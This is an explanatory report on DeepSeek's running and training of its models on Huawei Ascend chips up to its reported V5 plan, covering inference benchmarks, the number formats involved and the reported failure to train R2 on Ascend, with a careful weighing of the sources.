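# DeepSeek's use of Huawei Ascend chips for training and inference before the V5 plan of November 2026

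## Training, inference and the two companies' chips

On 3 November 2026 the Chinese newspaper STAR Market Daily reported that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, plans to pre-train its next model, V5, on Huawei's Ascend chips. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) gave an English account the next day. In 2025 DeepSeek reportedly tried to train another model, R2, on Ascend chips and failed.

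### Pre-training, post-training and inference

A language model is a large set of numbers, called weights, that a computer uses to calculate the likely next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Pre-training is the long first stage, in which engineers start from random weights and adjust them over trillions of tokens. Post-training is shorter and adapts the pre-trained model, for example to follow instructions or work through mathematics problems. Inference means running the finished model to answer requests.

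Training stages can require very different amounts of computing. V3, which DeepSeek released in December 2024, took 2.664 million chip-hours to pre-train, 119,000 to extend the length of text it could handle, and 5,000 to post-train, according to *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). DeepSeek has since expanded its post-training, which probably now takes a larger share of the total. Even so, a successful post-training run is weak evidence that the same chips could complete pre-training.

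Inference only runs the model forward, without changing its weights. The chips process the prompt, then produce the answer one token at a time. Requests are largely independent, so an operator can restart a crashed chip and rerun the lost requests. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (Yu, 2026) reports that, on a system of 16 Ascend 910 devices under sustained load, hardware faults killed the programs serving the model. Yu recommends a watchdog that restarts them automatically. The job, scoring other models' answers to tens of thousands of prompts, was still feasible.

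Training begins with the same forward pass, then measures the error in the model's predictions. A backward pass then calculates how much each weight contributed to that error. In V3, each matrix multiplication in a linear layer's forward pass required two more in the backward pass, one to carry the error to the previous layer and one to calculate the correction to the weights. A procedure called the optimizer then updates the weights. It needs additional memory to store running averages of past corrections for every weight. V3's 671 billion weights take up about 671 gigabytes at one byte each, a common format for inference. A 32-bit master copy for training takes up another 2.7 terabytes, not counting the optimizer's running averages.

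All the chips in a training run also work on one shared model and must exchange results at every step before starting the next, so one slow chip delays the rest. If a chip fails, engineers normally go back to the last saved copy of the model and repeat the lost work. An arithmetic error that would spoil a single answer during inference can end up in the model's weights during training. DeepSeek pre-trained V3 on 2,048 chips for almost two months and says it never had to roll the run back. As late as June 2026, *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026) described Chinese chipmakers as successful at inference but struggling with "the far more complex process of training".

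### Experts, kernels and number formats

DeepSeek's model designs add to the traffic between chips. V3 and its successors are mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks, or experts. In V3, a router picks 8 of 256 experts in each such layer, and one shared expert handles every token, so only 37 billion of the 671 billion weights are active for any one token. This saves a great deal of arithmetic, but the chips must still store all the weights, so engineers usually spread the experts over many chips, an arrangement called expert parallelism. DeepSeek trained V3 with the experts spread over 64 chips in eight servers, or four of each layer's 256 experts per chip. In each of these layers, every token had to travel to the chips that held its chosen experts, and the results had to travel back. The traffic between servers would have added about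 as much time as the computing took if DeepSeek had not found a way to run the two at the same time.

A kernel is a small program that performs one operation on a chip, such as multiplying two matrices. Standard kernels exist for common operations, but a new architecture often needs new ones. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the V4 model would have broken down into hundreds of small standard operations, so DeepSeek replaced most of them with fused kernels that each perform several operations. DeepSeek wrote these kernels in TileLang, a language that can target more than one make of chip.

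Programs use Nvidia's chips through a software layer called CUDA and Huawei's through one called CANN. Each has a driver, a runtime that manages the work, and libraries of ready-made kernels. To add up results held on different chips, for example, a program calls the NCCL library on Nvidia hardware and HCCL on Ascend. Huawei's own system paper, *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), describes moving existing work to CANN as "almost friction-free". In Yu's experience, however, two versions of DeepSeek's V4-Flash needed twelve patches to the Ascend serving software before they ran properly. Several of those faults came from the unusual combination of an added vision component and a model split across two groups of chips, and a more conventional set-up might have avoided them. But a laboratory training a new architecture also works with untested combinations, so Yu's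 account is probably the better guide to what DeepSeek would face.

A number stored in fewer bits takes less memory and less time to process. BF16, a common format for training, uses 16 bits, so a billion weights fill two gigabytes; in the 8-bit format FP8 they fill one. FP8 is a floating-point format, so it can represent both very small and very large values, though coarsely. INT8 also uses 8 bits, but its 256 values are evenly spaced. DeepSeek did most of V3's matrix multiplications in FP8, which in theory doubles their speed compared with BF16. According to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), no open-source large model had used FP8 for training before.

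Training in FP8 was difficult even on Nvidia's hardware. When an H800 chip adds up a long series of FP8 products, it keeps only about 14 bits of precision, and in a DeepSeek test with sums of 4,096 terms the error reached nearly 2%. To limit this error, DeepSeek's engineers moved the partial sums into 32-bit storage after every 128 terms. They also gave each small block of numbers its own scaling factor, so that one extreme value would not ruin the precision of all the others. In trials on two smaller models, the training loss (the measure of prediction error) stayed within 0.25% of the BF16 result.

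Model FLOPs utilization, or MFU, is the share of a chip's peak arithmetic speed that goes into useful model computation. If a chip can perform 100 trillion operations a second and 34 trillion of them go to the model, its MFU is 34%. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a paper from the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, reports that researchers there raised MFU from 11.67% to 34.22% while post-training the larger V4 model on Ascend chips. That increase lets the same chips finish the same work in about a third of the time. A claim that a company "trained on Ascend" therefore means little without the MFU, because a run can work correctly and still be too slow to be worth doing.

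### DeepSeek's models

DeepSeek reports that it trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips. R1, the reasoning model that followed a few weeks later, has the same architecture. The dates below come from DeepSeek's release list for developers (DeepSeek, 2026), and the details of V4.1-Flash come from its launch announcement (DeepSeek, 2026). In the release list, V3.1 follows R1 and its May 2025 revision, and there is no R2.

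| Model | Release | Description |
|---|---|---|
| V3 | 26 December 2024 | 671 billion weights, 37 billion active per token |
| R1 | 20 January 2025 | Reasoning model with V3's architecture |
| V3.1 | 21 August 2025 | Same size as V3; answers with or without a reasoning phase |
| V3.2 | 1 December 2025, after an experimental version on 29 September | Sparse attention, which makes long texts cheaper to process |
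| V4 | Preview on 24 April 2026; full release of V4-Pro on 13 August | V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion weights (49 billion active), V4-Flash 284 billion (13 billion active) |
| V4.1-Flash | 10 September 2026, revised on 17 October | 552 billion weights; 8 billion active when reading input, 16 billion when writing output |

V4-Pro has more than twice as many weights as V3, and DeepSeek pre-trained it on 33 trillion tokens, compared with 14.8 trillion for V3. By a common rule of thumb, pre-training computation is proportional to active weights multiplied by tokens, so V4-Pro took about three times as much as V3. If V5 continues the trend, Ascend chips would have to do considerably more computation than V3's training required, which occupied 2,048 H800s for two months.

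### The Ascend 910C and its SuperPoD

Huawei's main AI chip of 2025 was the Ascend 910C, and the 950 series followed in 2026. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* gives the fullest description of the 910C, which it calls the "Ascend 910". *SLAI T-Rex* identifies the CloudMatrix384's chip as the 910C. The 910C has two identical dies (pieces of silicon) in one package with eight stacks of memory. Each die has 24 cores for matrix arithmetic and 48 for simpler element-by-element work.

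Huawei sells these chips in a system it calls a SuperPoD. The CloudMatrix384 version links 384 Ascend chips and 192 of Huawei's general-purpose processors across 16 racks, four of which hold only switches. Huawei's engineers report that chips can exchange data almost as fast between servers as within one, with bandwidth less than 3% lower and less than a microsecond of added delay.

The SuperPoD's fast network suits mixture-of-experts models well. In DeepSeek's H800 cluster, fast links joined only the eight chips inside each server, and the network between servers had less than a third of their bandwidth. DeepSeek had to restrict each token to experts on at most four servers to limit the traffic between them. On a SuperPoD, Huawei's engineers could spread R1 over 160 chips, with one expert on each die, and keep all the traffic on the fast network. However, a SuperPoD holds only 384 chips,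 so a cluster of 2,048 would need six of them, connected by a separate, slower network.

The 910C's matrix and vector cores handle 16-bit floating-point numbers and INT8 but have no native support for FP8. This hardly matters for inference. Huawei's engineers converted R1 to INT8 and found its accuracy comparable to that of DeepSeek's own service on 16 benchmarks. It matters more for training, because the backward pass has to represent gradients that vary over a very wide range, and DeepSeek had built its training method for V3 around FP8. To train a similar model on the 910C, DeepSeek would have had to return to 16-bit arithmetic, which uses twice the memory per number, or develop a different 8-bit method.

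### Why DeepSeek is moving toward Ascend

US export controls restrict the sale of advanced AI chips to China. Nvidia designed the H800, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips, for Chinese buyers under the rules of October 2022. The US government restricted the H800 as well a year after those rules. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, an analysis for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, write that DeepSeek "has models but cannot buy the compute it needs". Huawei, in their view, makes chips but has no leading AI laboratory to prove that they work.

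The Chinese government also presses companies to rely less on American technology. DeepSeek trained V3.1 with UE8M0, a scaling format for FP8. eWeek's *DeepSeek V3.1 Outperforms Popular R1 in Benchmarks* links the format to China's next generation of chips and places the choice in the context of this government pressure.

A company that is short of Nvidia chips can run inference on Ascend and keep its Nvidia chips for training. This frees up scarce hardware at much less risk than training on Ascend. Growing use of Ascend at DeepSeek therefore does not by itself mean that the company has moved training to Ascend.

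### How to weigh the evidence

Technical papers from the companies are the best evidence available, mainly because readers can check their numbers against each other. DeepSeek reports that pre-training V3 took 2.664 million chip-hours on 2,048 chips. That works out to 54 days, which fits its statement that pre-training took less than two months. But companies choose what to publish. DeepSeek's cost figures for V3 leave out earlier research and test runs, and a developer has little reason to write a paper about an abandoned training run.

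Official statements give less detail and often serve the interests of whoever issues them. James (2026), in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*, reported the Shenzhen government's claim that a cluster of 1,000 Ascend chips had handled the post-training of V4-Pro. That claim alone establishes little about speed or reliability. *SLAI T-Rex*, which covers the same kind of work, is far more useful because it breaks down where the time went. Before the researchers' improvements, communication between chips accounted for 52.2% of the time that the chips spent running kernels. In December 2026 DeepSeek said that its own operations had validated Ascend for inference "at the highest standards", as Chu (2026) reported for the state-run Global Times in *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code*. The statement is a strong endorsement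 of Ascend for inference but does not cover pre-training.

Named outside experts risk their reputations on what they write, and readers can see what they had access to. Yu ran the chips and published error codes. Shan and Patel also measured a newer Ascend chip. They expect DeepSeek to use mainly Huawei's technology by 2028, or even 2027, but this forecast deserves less weight than their measurements.

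The R2 story and the V5 plan both depend on unnamed sources, which are the hardest kind to assess. 东方财富网's *国芯训练国模！DeepSeek下一代大模型计划用昇腾芯片训练* (2026), which carries the Chinese text of the V5 report, attributes the plan to several people in the industry's supply chain. Such people may well know about chip orders and deliveries without knowing how DeepSeek intends to divide the work between Nvidia and Ascend. TechNode's article and the Chinese text are the same report in two languages, so they count as one source.

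## Running V3 and R1 on Ascend, January to June 2025

### The New Year deployment

DeepSeek's models first ran on Ascend at scale around the Lunar New Year of 2025, about a week after the release of R1. STAR Market Daily described this in its November 2026 report on V5, which 东方财富网 republished, with details from 昇腾崛起 ("The Rise of Ascend"), a book by Fang Xingdong, a media scholar at Zhejiang University. According to Fang, Huawei's leaders decided on 28 January, Lunar New Year's Eve, that Huawei Cloud should support DeepSeek's models as fast as possible. By 30 January Huawei and DeepSeek had deployed and checked more than 3,000 Ascend chips, and V3 and R1 were running in Huawei Cloud's Gui'an data centre. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, spent the holiday directing the teams handling the surge in users.

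Three days is probably too short to install 3,000 chips, so most of them must already have been in the data centre. Only Fang's book gives the chip count, but reports from the time support the outline of its account. *Huawei cloud unit powers DeepSeek models in China's bid for AI autonomy* (Jiang, 2025) reported that on Saturday 1 February Huawei Cloud announced a V3 and R1 service with SiliconFlow, a Beijing start-up that runs models for other companies. SiliconFlow charged 1 yuan (about 13 US cents) per million input tokens for V3 and 4 yuan for R1. Huawei said performance matched that of DeepSeek's models running on "global premium" GPUs. Neither company named the chips, so the first service may have used the 910C, an older Ascend chip or both.

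The joint service's starting date is slightly uncertain. STAR Market Daily puts it in January. According to the summary attached to Caixin's *Boost Inference to Follow in DeepSeek’s Footsteps, AI Veteran Tells Chinese Firms* (2025), SiliconFlow was running V3 on Ascend as early as December 2024, after using Nvidia's H100 for the older V2, and switched because of cost. But that summary is AI-generated and lists the service under the month of each model's launch, so it may have confused the model's launch date with the service's. On 20 February zhangxinyue (2025) reported for the Chinese outlet TMTPost that SiliconFlow's platform had more than three million users. That figure covers the whole platform, not just DeepSeek's models on Ascend.

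Huawei Cloud and SiliconFlow ran this service, which was separate from DeepSeek's own app and developer interface. Soon after R1's release, a rumour spread that DeepSeek itself was running R1 on the 910C. T0@st, in *Reports Suggest DeepSeek Running Inference on Huawei Ascend 910C AI GPUs*, traced it to a social media post by one AI enthusiast, and a reader replied that the post's evidence concerned only small models derived from R1. Huawei's engineers later said DeepSeek ran V3 and R1 on Nvidia H800s. However, DeepSeek did encourage others to use Ascend by including a section on Huawei's chips in its instructions for running V3.

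### The claim of 60% of an H100

In early 2025 several technology sites reported that the 910C delivered 60% of the H100's inference performance. The Tom's Hardware article *DeepSeek research suggests Huawei's Ascend 910C delivers 60% of Nvidia H100 inference* credited the figure to tests by DeepSeek researchers. It did not specify the model, number format, benchmark or batch size (the number of requests a chip handles together). Without these details, nobody can repeat the test or know what the 60% measures.

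The reports all seem to go back to one article. TrendForce's *DeepSeek Reportedly Reveals Huawei’s Ascend 910C Reaches 60% of NVIDIA H100’s Inference* traced two of them to the Chinese outlet AGI Hunt. Qi, in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, identified it as an account on the messaging service WeChat and gave the figure as "up to 60 percent", which is a weaker claim. Qi also wrote that the chip reached this level in "reasoning tasks", probably a translation error, since Chinese uses the same word, 推理, for reasoning and inference. Zuhair, in *Huawei’s Upcoming Ascend 910C AI Chip Could Trigger Another Market Sell-Off*, cited only "Chinese media sources". xpu.pub's *Huawei Ascend 910* refers to "since-deleted DeepSeek reports", so DeepSeek may have published something at first.

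Tom's Hardware also probably misidentified a speaker when it quoted "DeepSeek's Yuchen Jin" as saying that long-term training reliability was a critical weakness of Chinese chips. In a May 2024 profile, Hyperbolic (2024), a company that sells access to AI computing, introduced a Yuchen Jin as its co-founder and chief technology officer. If this is the same person, the warning came from an outsider, and AGI Hunt or the sites that translated it may have made a similar mistake about who ran the test. The 60% is plausible as a rough early figure, but too poorly documented to support any argument about what DeepSeek could do with Ascend.

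### Separating the prompt from the answer

Engineers from Huawei and SiliconFlow published much better evidence in June 2025 in *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384*. They ran the full R1 on 256 of the 384 chips in a SuperPoD and gave the settings for each measurement.

Their system splits every request into two stages and gives each stage its own chips. In the first stage, prefill, the chips process all the tokens of the prompt together, which takes a lot of arithmetic. Prefill produces the first token of the answer and the key-value cache, a store of intermediate results for every token so far. The cache saves the chips from reprocessing the whole text for each new token. The second stage, decode, produces the rest of the answer one token at a time. Each step takes little arithmetic per request, but the chips must read the weights and the growing cache from memory, so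 memory speed is often the limit.

In the test, 96 chips handled prefill in six groups of 16, and one group of 160 chips handled decode. When a prefill group finished a prompt, it sent the cache over the network to the decode group. An operator can assign more chips to prefill for long documents or more to decode for long answers.

The servers' ordinary memory forms a shared pool that stores caches from earlier requests. If a new request begins with text the system has already processed, such as earlier turns of a conversation, any chip can fetch the stored results. When half of the prompt tokens came from this pool, the first token of the answer arrived 34% sooner.

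### Spreading the experts over 320 dies

Each prefill group has 32 dies, two per chip, and each die holds ten experts: eight of R1's 256 routed experts, a copy of the shared expert and a spare copy of one routed expert. Of the decode group's 320 dies, 256 hold one routed expert each, 32 hold a copy of the shared expert, and 32 hold a spare copy of a routed expert. The spares help because some experts receive far more tokens than others, and without them the other dies would have to wait for the busiest one.

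DeepSeek's own decode system used 144 H800s with three experts on each. With one expert per die, no expert has to wait for another on the same die, but almost every token has to be sent to another die.

Huawei's engineers sped up this traffic in several ways. They had each die write directly into the receiving die's memory, which avoids a copying engine that is slow to start. They also converted each token's data to 8-bit values before sending it, which cut the message from about 14 kilobytes to 7.5. With the experts spread over 256 dies, sending the tokens out took 152 microseconds, compared with 194 for DeepSeek's software on the same number of H800s. Returning the results took 149 microseconds, compared with 360. But the sending speed per die fell from 71 to 54 gigabytes a second as the number of dies grew from 8 to 256.

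The system hides part of the remaining delay by processing two batches at once. While one batch passes through the attention calculation, which relates each token to the earlier ones, the other passes through the experts. This raised throughput by 23% to 31% in prefill. In decode the gain was only 6% to 9%, because the fast network left little delay to hide.

### Converting R1 to INT8

The simplest way to run DeepSeek's FP8 weights on the 910C is to convert them to 16 bits, but that doubles their size. Huawei Cloud Developer Alliance's *Deploy DeepSeek‑V3 on Ascend*, a guide from early 2025, calls for four servers with eight 64-gigabyte chips each to run V3. That number is consistent with 16-bit weights, which take up about 1,340 gigabytes. Two such servers have 1,024 gigabytes, which is enough for the 8-bit weights but not the 16-bit ones.

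SiliconFlow therefore converted R1 to INT8, which stores each value as a whole number that the software multiplies by a scale to approximate the original. Most of the work in INT8 conversion goes into preventing the loss of small values when a group contains an outlier. If the largest value in a group is 6.35, a scale of 0.05 turns it into 127, the top of the INT8 range, and turns 0.2 into 4. If the group also contains an outlier of 63.5, the scale has to rise to 0.5, and 0.2 rounds to zero.

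For each matrix multiplication, the engineers searched for the scale s that minimizes the error

‖Q(W·s)(s⁻¹·X) − WX‖

where W is the weight matrix, X its input and Q the rounding to INT8. Multiplying the weights by s and dividing the inputs by it leaves the exact product unchanged, but it can move large values to whichever side tolerates rounding better. The engineers also transformed some layers to spread out their outliers, and kept sensitive parts, such as certain normalization layers, in 16- or 32-bit formats. They did the search once, in advance, and the model needed no further training.

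On the 16 accuracy benchmarks, the converted model scored at most 0.73 percentage points below DeepSeek's own R1 service, and slightly above it on five. The largest gap was on a test of factual questions in Chinese. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* reports that DeepSeek itself has also converted its models to INT8 to run them on the 910C.

### Throughput and latency

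*Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* gives the following speeds per chip for prompts of about 4,000 tokens. SGLang is an open-source program for serving models.

| System | Prefill, tokens per second | Decode, tokens per second | Time between a user's tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | 5,655 | 1,943 | 49.4 ms |
| H800, DeepSeek's live service | 4,026 | 1,850 | about 50 ms |
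| H800, DeepSeek's test profile | 7,839 | 2,325 | about 50 ms |
| H100 with SGLang | 6,288 | 2,172 | about 56 ms |

The paper's abstract gives a higher prefill speed, 6,688 tokens per second, but this is a projection based on a perfectly even load across the experts. During decoding, the model predicts one extra token at each step and checks it in the next. The decode speed depends on the engineers' assumption that 70% of these predictions would be right. The H100 test used the same assumption.

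Decode throughput depends on the latency allowed. At 49.4 milliseconds per token, each user receives about 20 tokens a second, and each chip serves 96 requests at once. When the engineers required less than 15 milliseconds per token, the batch shrank to 8 requests and each chip's throughput fell to 538 tokens per second, a little more than a quarter of its throughput at 49.4 milliseconds. A company offering the faster speed would therefore need several times as many chips to serve the same traffic.

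Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's brute force AI tactic seems to be working* reported that the system could outperform both the H800 and the H100. Per chip, the 910C reached about 90% of the H100's speed in both stages and beat only DeepSeek's live service, which had to handle real and uneven traffic. Huawei bases its claim to lead mainly on throughput divided by peak arithmetic speed, where the 910C is ahead in decode because its peak is about a quarter lower. That ratio measures how well the software uses the chip, but a buyer would care more about cost and power. Still, 90% of an H100's speed on a model of this size is a strong result, and well above the 60% in early reports.

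### What carries over to training

Some of this success carries over to training, because the forward pass of a training run uses many of the same operations. Huawei's attention kernel reached 65.4% of the chip's peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic, almost the same as the 66.7% that DeepSeek's kernel reached on the H800. The 160 decode chips also had to synchronize at every layer. Slow matrix arithmetic or a weak network inside the SuperPoD would have shown up in these tests.

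The engineers had no reason to run a backward pass, which needs its own kernels. Their INT8 method is also hard to use for training, because it relies on searching in advance for scales that suit the finished weights, and training changes the weights at every step.

The tests also provide little evidence about whether the chips can run in sync for weeks. They used 256 chips inside one SuperPoD, an eighth of the number DeepSeek used to pre-train V3. The six prefill groups work independently, so if one fails, the other five can continue, whereas in a training run all of them would have to stop.

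The project behind MindSpore, Huawei's framework for building and training models, announced "end-to-end" support for V3 on Ascend, including training and fine-tuning, and published code and tutorials. Developers could start from these, but publishing training code takes far less work than completing a pre-training run with it.

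## DeepSeek's attempt to train R2 on Ascend, 2025

In the first half of 2025, DeepSeek reportedly tried to train its next reasoning model, R2, on Huawei's Ascend chips, while Huawei's engineers were speeding up R1's inference on Ascend. The Financial Times reported on 14 August that the attempt had failed. DeepSeek and Huawei did not respond to the newspaper's requests for comment, and nearly everything publicly known about the attempt comes from that article.

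### The Financial Times report

All the newspaper's sources for the episode were unnamed, and some claims had more of them than others.

| Claim | Sources |
|---|---|
| After R1's release in January 2025, Chinese officials encouraged DeepSeek to use Ascend chips instead of Nvidia's | Three people |
| DeepSeek had persistent technical problems training R2 on Ascend, so it used Nvidia chips for training and Ascend for inference | The same three people |
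| Huawei sent engineers to DeepSeek's office, but DeepSeek still could not complete a successful training run on Ascend | Two people |
| These problems were the main reason R2 missed its planned launch in May | One person |

These groups may overlap, so the whole account could rest on as few as three people.

The first claim fits other Chinese companies' experience at the time. In the same week, China's internet regulator summoned Tencent, ByteDance, Baidu and several smaller firms to justify their purchases of Nvidia's H20, a chip that Nvidia had weakened to comply with US export rules. TrendForce's *DeepSeek R2 Model Launch Reportedly Delayed Amid Huawei Ascend Chip Hurdles* (2025) cites Reuters for this. "Encouraged" could mean anything from a suggestion to heavy pressure, but DeepSeek was able to go back to Nvidia, so the officials probably did not impose a strict ban.

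The second claim has the most support but little detail. insideHPC's *DeepSeek Model Delay Forces Use of NVIDIA GPUs* (2025) quotes the newspaper's phrase "persistent technical issues", which doesn't specify what went wrong.

DeepSeek reportedly had Huawei engineers in its office. That makes inexperience with the chips a less likely explanation for its trouble training R2 on Ascend, although the engineers may have arrived late or had too little time. According to TrendForce's summary, DeepSeek was still working with Huawei in August to get R2 running on Ascend for inference.

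The Financial Times report has some outside support. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, published on 8 September, the chip analysts Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) wrote that the use of Huawei chips had delayed the training of DeepSeek's next model. They added that they had said the same in *DeepSeek Debrief* (Zhou, Kourabi and Patel, 2025), published on 3 July, six weeks before the Financial Times report, so they were not just repeating the newspaper. However, they did not explain how they knew, and the same people may have talked to both them and the Financial Times. The Wall Street Journal published its own account in January 2026.

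### What the report left out

The Financial Times did not report which Ascend chip DeepSeek used, the size of the cluster, the stage of training or how far any run got. Without these details, it is hard to judge how badly the attempt reflects on Huawei's hardware.

The chip was most likely the 910C or its predecessor, the 910B. TweakTown's *Huawei pressure blamed for DeepSeek's next-gen AI model delay* names the 910C, but other summaries of the Financial Times report don't specify a model. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024, most of them 910Bs, and would ship 805,000 in 2025, including 653,000 910Cs. So at the start of 2025, most of the recent Ascend chips in Chinese data centres were probably 910Bs. If DeepSeek used those, the failure is weaker evidence about the 910C, and weaker still about the 950 series that followed.

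It also matters whether DeepSeek had access to a SuperPoD, with its fast internal network, or only to ordinary Ascend servers with slower links between them, and how many chips it used. A failure on a few hundred chips would suggest a basic fault in the chips or their software, while a failure on several thousand might come from the general difficulty of keeping so many machines working together.

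The most important omission is probably the stage of training. "Training R2" could mean pre-training a new model, or post-training an existing one, which is how DeepSeek made R1 from V3. Pre-training takes far more computation. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek launches upgraded AI system with stronger agent capability* puts the cost of training R1 at less than $300,000. That figure must cover only the post-training, because spread over the 2.664 million chip-hours of V3's pre-training it would come to about 11 cents an hour, far too little for an H800. If DeepSeek failed to pre-train R2 on Ascend, it might still have managed a job the size of R1's post-training, but if it failed at post-training, the chips or software were much further from being ready.

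DeepSeek planned to release R2 by the end of May. If the model needed new pre-training that took 54 days, as V3's did, and a month of post-training, DeepSeek would have had to start by early March. Officials reportedly began to encourage the use of Ascend when R1 was released, only about six weeks earlier. That is very little time to move a training system built for Nvidia's chips to different hardware, so DeepSeek may have begun preparing earlier, planned only to post-train R2, or tried Ascend in smaller test runs while the main work continued on Nvidia chips.

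Finally, "successful" is ambiguous. A training run can fail because it keeps crashing, because the model does not learn properly, or because it would take too long to finish. Either of the first two would mean that the system did not work, while the third might mean only that DeepSeek could train faster on Nvidia's chips.

### Details that later articles added

Dozens of outlets repeated the story within days, and several added or changed details. Reuters had no sources of its own, and its report, *DeepSeek's launch of new AI model delayed by Huawei chip issues* (Mishra, 2025), only relays the Financial Times story. But SiliconANGLE's *DeepSeek R2 model release reportedly held back by faulty Huawei chips* (2025) attributes the three anonymous sources to Reuters, which makes it look as if two news organizations had confirmed the story separately.

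SiliconANGLE also changed the timing, writing that officials told DeepSeek to use Huawei's chips after the US government stopped sales of the H20 in April. The Financial Times reported that officials encouraged DeepSeek to do so after it released R1 in January, when Chinese companies could still buy the H20 legally. If that timing is right, DeepSeek did not turn to Ascend because it had just lost its supply of H20s. If officials had instead waited until April, DeepSeek would have had only a few weeks to train R2 before its planned launch.

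The number of failed attempts is unclear. The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues* describes "a failed attempt", TrendForce refers to "unsuccessful attempts", and the headline of Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek reportedly urged by Chinese authorities to train new model on Huawei* mentions "multiple failures". All three were summarizing the same article, so the plural is not evidence of separate runs. Tom's Hardware also says Huawei's engineers went to DeepSeek's data centres, while other summaries say they went to its office.

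Some outlets gave technical causes for the failure. Tom's Hardware reports that DeepSeek ran into unstable performance, slow connections between chips and the limits of Huawei's CANN software. Slashdot's *Dodgy Huawei Chips Nearly Sunk DeepSeek's Next-Gen R2 Model*, quoting the technology site The Register, lists much the same three problems and calls them "insurmountable". These were common complaints about Ascend chips in general, and SiliconANGLE presents them that way, attributing them to analysts and an outside researcher. They may well explain what happened at DeepSeek, but none of the three people who described the failed training is known to have given them as the cause.

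The Register also reported that DeepSeek struggled for "months" and then started again on H20s. Both claims are plausible. Nearly seven months passed between R1's release and the Financial Times article, and Tom's Hardware reports that DeepSeek had 30,000 H20s, along with 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s. Tom's Hardware wrongly describes all 50,000 chips as the cluster that trained R1. DeepSeek trained V3 on only 2,048 H800s, so 50,000 is more likely an estimate of all the chips the company could use. If that estimate is even roughly right, DeepSeek had enough Nvidia chips to continue work on R2 without Ascend.

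Ritwik Gupta, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told the Financial Times that Huawei's software was thought to be inferior to Nvidia's and that Huawei had "growing pains" in using Ascend for training. He expected Huawei to overcome them and said leading models trained on its chips were "a matter of time."

Gupta was assessing Huawei's prospects and did not claim to have seen DeepSeek's runs, so the comment does not confirm the failure. Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025) used the same quotation to support the broader claim that Chinese chipmakers were catching up fast. Gupta's prediction was reasonable, but it is hard to disprove because it had no date. A year later, researchers in Shenzhen post-trained V4-Pro on Ascend, which partly fulfilled the prediction, and pre-training V5 on Ascend would fulfil much more of it.

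### Other explanations for the delay

DeepSeek never announced a launch date for R2. The idea that it was late is based on an early 2025 Reuters report, citing three people, that the company first planned to release R2 in May and was trying to do so sooner. DeepSeek wanted the model to write better code and to reason in languages other than English. By August, several other explanations for the missed date were circulating.

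One reported reason for R2's delay was that DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, was not satisfied with its performance. The Information, a technology news site, reported this on 26 June, citing two people with knowledge of the situation, according to *DeepSeek's R2 AI Model Could Create Too Much Demand for Nvidia Chips* (Sophia, 2025), a Reuters summary. DeepSeek's engineers had spent several months refining R2 while they waited for Liang's approval, and the company had sent technical specifications to some cloud providers so that they could prepare to host it. In August the Financial Times also reported that Liang was unhappy with R2's progress and wanted more time to improve it.

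This account suggests that DeepSeek probably had a working R2 by June, since engineers cannot refine a model for months unless some version of it exists. That is hard to reconcile with the simplest reading of the Ascend story, that R2 was late because DeepSeek could not train it. If no Ascend run had succeeded, DeepSeek must have trained the June version on Nvidia chips. The Ascend attempt may therefore have ended by the spring or continued alongside the Nvidia work. Either way, it could have delayed DeepSeek early in the year, but by June the immediate obstacle seems to have been R2's quality. Tom's Hardware noted in August that nobody outside DeepSeek knew whether R2 had finished pre-training, so the June version may have been incomplete or smaller.

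A shortage of Nvidia chips was another explanation, and some outlets misreported it. According to Sophia, The Information's sources for it were employees of large Chinese cloud companies, who were worried about inference. Most of their R1 customers ran the model on H20s, which Nvidia had been unable to sell in China since April. If R2 was popular, the cloud companies would not have enough chips to serve it. TechNode reported instead that the H20 restrictions had delayed R2's development, an understandable mistake given The Information's headline, "DeepSeek's Progress Stalled by U.S. Export Controls". A shortage of chips for running R2 would limit how many people could use it, but would not by itself stop DeepSeek from finishing it. The shortage would also give DeepSeek a strong reason to keep working on Ascend inference after training had failed, because cloud companies could then serve R2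 without H20s.

Others claimed that a chip shortage had slowed training. According to TrendForce, the Chinese outlet Mydrivers cited industry sources who said a severe lack of high-end GPUs had made DeepSeek's training much less efficient. Patel and colleagues argued that without export controls, China would have had enough computing power for R2 and V4 to be out already. They were making a case for stricter controls and offered no evidence about DeepSeek's training schedule. Still, a shortage would help explain why DeepSeek tried Ascend and why losing months on it would hurt the company.

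The Financial Times reported that R2 was also held back by slow data labelling, in which people write or grade examples for a model to learn from. Developers mostly need labelling for post-training, and a delay there would have held up R2 whichever chips DeepSeek used. Mydrivers instead reported that R1 had relied on OpenAI's existing training data, while R2 needed far more data and the available Chinese material was poor. This account is much less credible, at least as stated, because OpenAI does not publish the data behind its main models. Mydrivers may have been referring to the common allegation that DeepSeek trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models.

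Several of these causes could have acted together. A failed attempt on Ascend would have used up time and engineers, a shortage of Nvidia chips would have made it harder to catch up, and a chief executive who wanted a better model would have extended the delay. The evidence that DeepSeek tried to train on Ascend and went back to Nvidia is fairly good. It rests on three people behind the newspaper's account and an earlier claim from analysts. The evidence that this was the main cause of the delay is much weaker, because it comes from one person whose employer is unknown. If that person worked at DeepSeek, for example, they might have preferred to blame the chips instead of the model.

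### The fate of the R2 name

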